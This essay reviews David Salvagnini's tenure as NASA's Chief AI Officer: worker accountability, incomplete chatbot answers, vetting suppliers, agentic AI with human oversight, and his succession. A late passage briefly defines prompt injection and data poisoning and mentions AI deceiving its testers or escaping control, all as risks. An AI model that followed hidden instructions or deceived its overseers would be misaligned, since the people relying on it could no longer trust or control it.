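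The closest follow-up is an interview NASA (2026) recorded in May for its *Houston We Have a Podcast*. The host recalled the Summer of AI and asked Kevin Murphy, by then acting in Salvagnini's posts, how his team was training the workforce. Murphy said the opportunities were "primarily discussion based" and that NASA was still working out how to help people learn to use AI more effectively. There was also some formal teaching, since Salvagnini had referred staff to a course on writing prompts in September 2025. But the campaign doesn't seem to have grown into a structured programme for everyone.

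### Who answers for the work

Salvagnini told staff at a town hall in May 2024, "We're not outsourcing our thinking to the AI," according to Payload's *NASA Stresses Responsible Use of AI In Town Hall*. He argued in almost every interview that employees are responsible for their work whether or not AI helped with it. That July he told Hurley, in *How NASA's new officer is helping to launch generative AI*, that he preferred the term "augmented intelligence" for this reason. He thought some staff worried that colleagues would put questions to a "black-box technology" and accept the answers without thinking.

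The rule is useful because an analyst who cannot blame the chatbot for a wrong cost estimate has a reason to check the figures before sending them out. NASA would presumably also hold the analyst responsible for an error in a spreadsheet.

Employees who have a reason to check an AI's results also need to be able to check them. Salvagnini told Aerospace America that employees should understand the data behind a result, or at least something of how the AI reached it. An engineer who trained a model on her own photographs of cracked welds can do that, but an employee using a commercial chatbot usually can't, because the supplier may not disclose the training data and nobody can fully trace how the model produced a particular sentence.

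The rule can also put the blame on the wrong person, because someone else may have chosen a poor tool or set a deadline that left no time for checking. Salvagnini accepted part of this, since he repeatedly said that NASA had to give its staff training and "guardrails". He doesn't seem to have said who should be responsible for an error that a well-trained employee looks for carefully and still misses.

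### Tested systems and office chatbots

Salvagnini worried much less about the AI that NASA had used for decades. In a June 2024 interview with Payload, *Prompting NASA's New AI Chief, David Salvagnini*, he said that engineers rigorously test the AI in autonomous systems and that scientists review one another's work. Generative AI was different because NASA was about to give it to everyone through commercial products that the agency was still learning to assess. He later told Bordoloi that generative AI can "hallucinate", or make things up, whereas a flight control computer follows rules and behaves predictably.

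NASA tests software according to how much depends on it. Salvagnini said that human spaceflight systems must meet the highest standards, while an internal timecard program gets lighter tests. This works as long as each program is used for the purpose it was tested for, but a chatbot may not be. Suppose an engineer preparing for a design review asks an office chatbot to summarise every valve failure in an old programme. The chatbot has passed the checks for an office tool, but its summary could affect the design of a spacecraft. Engineers will test the valve thoroughly later, which should catch many mistakes, but they are less likely to test for a kind of failure the summary omitted.

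Salvagnini had seen omissions like this himself. In mid-2024 he told Federal News Network that he had deliberately asked very broad questions of a prototype built by a colleague and got narrow answers. He noticed because he already knew enough about the subject to judge whether an answer was complete. He told Hurley that generative AI is very good at giving a grammatically well-formed answer, but that the answer may still be incomplete.

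This is probably his most useful warning, and it is also where the rule about accountability is weakest. People often ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know well, so although they can check each fact in the answer, they may not notice when one is missing.

His first remedy, in 2024, was to teach staff to write better prompts, since a badly formed question can produce an incomplete answer. That should help, but his own test suggests its limits, because he had deliberately asked for a broad answer and still got a narrow one. By 2025 he was also telling staff to ask which sources an answer was based on and to verify that those sources were complete. He told Bordoloi that a convincing answer might reflect only a fraction of the available data.

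The second remedy is better, but the employee needs something to compare the sources with. If the chatbot cites 12 reports on valve failures and the archive holds 40, an engineer could check all 12 citations and find nothing wrong. To notice the missing reports, she would need a catalogue of the archive or a colleague who had worked on the old programme. The catalogue was part of Salvagnini's other job, and the need for it is perhaps the most practical argument for his frequent point that AI depends on data.

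He did not always follow his own advice about sources. In the September 2025 slides, he told project managers that "studies show" 93% of them see a positive return from AI tools, but he did not cite any.

Faulty pictures were an easier problem. Salvagnini told several interviewers about AI images of astronauts whose American flags had too few stars or stripes, an error anyone could find by counting. He also worried that staff could not tell where an image's material came from and might infringe copyright. In July 2024 he was drafting rules on the use of AI images. By May 2026, according to Murphy, NASA did not use AI to make pictures that people could mistake for real mission images, and it labelled the AI images it did use. It isn't clear how much of this came from Salvagnini's draft.

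### Approved tools and suppliers' claims

Salvagnini argued that staff would turn to outside chatbots if NASA offered none. This is plausible, but he gave no figures for how many employees were doing so or how many stopped when NASA offered its own. People may also keep using an outside tool because it is better.

Even approved AI tools can expose sensitive files that were stored with the wrong permissions. If a manager saves a list of salaries in a shared folder that too many people can open, it might go unnoticed for years, but a chatbot with access to the folder could show it to the first person who asks about pay. Salvagnini had recognised this risk by 2025. He told Bordoloi that NASA was reinforcing the use of sensitivity labels on files in SharePoint and Teams, Microsoft's document-sharing and collaboration products, so that AI tools would not show them to people without permission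 to see them. This protection depends on thousands of employees labelling their files correctly.

Companies that build spacecraft systems for NASA test their own work, and NASA then has to be satisfied with the results, an arrangement Salvagnini called "trust but verify". He was less sure that NASA could believe a small company hurrying to sell a hiring tool if it said the tool was reliable and free of bias. Aerospace America added the example of a tutoring company whose software, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had automatically rejected older applicants.

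He also worried about established suppliers, because they were adding AI to products NASA already used. "That's nice, but how do we verify?" he asked.

NASA can do some of this checking without the supplier's help. Staff could submit pairs of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's age and see whether the scores differ. Keeping up with changes is harder, because a supplier can replace the model inside a product with an update, and staff can then learn little about the new version from the earlier test. Repeating every test after every update would take a large staff, and Salvagnini did not explain how NASA would decide which products to test again.

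### From chatbots to agents

In 2024 Salvagnini usually had particular uses for generative AI in mind, such as writing a regular financial report from new figures, answering employees' questions about retirement, helping to draft contract requirements or letting a flight controller query a manual. By July 2025 he was describing a "grassroots" approach, in which NASA gave people the tools, helped them get comfortable using them and let the uses emerge.

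This approach makes sense for an official who had said that he understood only a small part of NASA, because a contracts officer, for example, knows which of her own tasks are repetitive. But it favours whatever staff find convenient, which may not be what helps NASA most. Salvagnini called it "rather successful" without saying how much time it saved or how many errors it avoided. Murphy said in 2026 that staff had submitted more than 600 examples of using AI in prototype work. That suggests plenty of activity, but the number includes older kinds of AI and doesn't show how many of the prototypes were useful.

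The Crew Medical Officer Decision Assistant, which Salvagnini discussed in 2025, does not fit easily into his division between tested systems and generative AI. It helps astronauts interpret medical data when they cannot reach mission control. GovCIO Media & Research's *Generative AI Demands Federal Workforce Readiness, Officials Say* (2025) reported his explanation that an ultrasound image looks different in near-zero gravity, so developers would have to retrain the model for those conditions. Telling an astronaut to check the assistant's answer would achieve little, because an astronaut who is not a doctor may be unable to tell whether it has overlooked a possible diagnosis, and there may be no doctor to ask. The tool would need the kind of testing NASA gives spacecraft systems, even though the astronaut would use it much as an office worker uses a chatbot.

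The bigger change was his interest in agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering a question. In September 2025 he listed developing it for "business workflows" among his team's areas of focus. But he told Bordoloi that NASA was still in the early stages with it and that high-risk work needed a "human-in-the-loop", a person who oversees the AI and can step in.

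Agents make that harder. An agent collecting overdue status reports might read forty project folders, e-mail the managers and update a schedule. If it misreads one folder, it may send the wrong e-mail before anyone looks at the schedule. A person could approve each step, but that would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Salvagnini does not seem to have said publicly which steps would need approval. NASA had probably made little use of agents by May 2026, when Murphy advised staff against letting a chatbot answer all their e-mails and said that AI was not making decisions for the agency.

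Salvagnini also named three technical risks to Bordoloi. One, which he had also raised in 2024, was model drift, in which a model becomes less reliable over time, often because the data it receives no longer resembles its training data. The others were prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document so that an AI tool reading it will follow them, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. He mentioned these only briefly and did not describe NASA's defences.

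Salvagnini told staff that AI would not take their jobs, and his slides listed the idea that it would replace humans at work as a "myth". He was predicting decisions he did not control, and he offered little evidence beyond the uses NASA had in mind at the time.

In his published interviews from 2024 and 2025 and in his slides, Salvagnini did not discuss some of the most serious risks associated with AI, including advanced systems escaping human control, models deceiving the people who test them, and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also did not discuss the electricity that data centres use. His interviewers mostly asked how NASA was using AI, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thought about these subjects.

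### Departure and succession

Salvagnini began leaving NASA on 31 October 2025 under the Deferred Resignation Program, which let federal employees resign but stay on the payroll, usually on paid leave, until a later departure date. Edwards (2026), in *Kevin Murphy Named NASA's Acting Chief AI Officer, CDO*, reported that Salvagnini had announced his departure on LinkedIn around the start of 2026. He planned to retire that spring after more than four decades of federal service.

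Salvagnini had been CAIO for more than 17 months when he began his departure. One report that he left after four months for a job at the Pentagon is false.

He probably retired as planned, but no announcement from him or NASA confirming it has turned up. There is no public sign of a new job either.

Murphy took over both posts on an acting basis on 30 November 2025. It is unclear who ran the office in the month before. Bordoloi's interview, dated 18 November, still gave Salvagnini both titles, so he may have kept them while he handed over his work, or the magazine may have published an earlier conversation. Murphy said in May 2026 that his post as the science directorate's chief data officer was still his "primary job", so unlike Salvagnini, he held the two agency-wide posts on top of other work.

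NASA still listed Murphy as acting in both posts in August 2026. The following month the Deputy Administrator, Matt Anderson, announced a new directive in a note to staff, which Cowing (2026) published in full in *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI*. Anderson gave a single Chief Data and AI Officer authority over the governance of both data and AI at NASA. Each centre, directorate and staff office would also appoint one senior official for both subjects. Salvagnini had suggested in 2024 that data governance and AI governance might eventually merge.

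The officer gained power in some respects, but not on the governance board. Under the 2024 directive, the Chief Data Officer had made the final decision on the Data Governance Board. Anderson made himself chair of the new Data and AI Governance Board, with the Chief Data and AI Officer as vice-chair.

Anderson also wrote that NASA had received more than 1,400 submissions on the need for better data infrastructure, and that staff could wait weeks or months for data the agency already had. He had reason to stress the problem because he was arguing for his own reform, but it was much the same problem Salvagnini had set out to solve in 2023. Anderson planned a searchable platform for NASA's significant data and a rule of sharing by default with authorised staff. He did not say who would be the Chief Data and AI Officer, and by early December 2026 no permanent appointment was publicly known.
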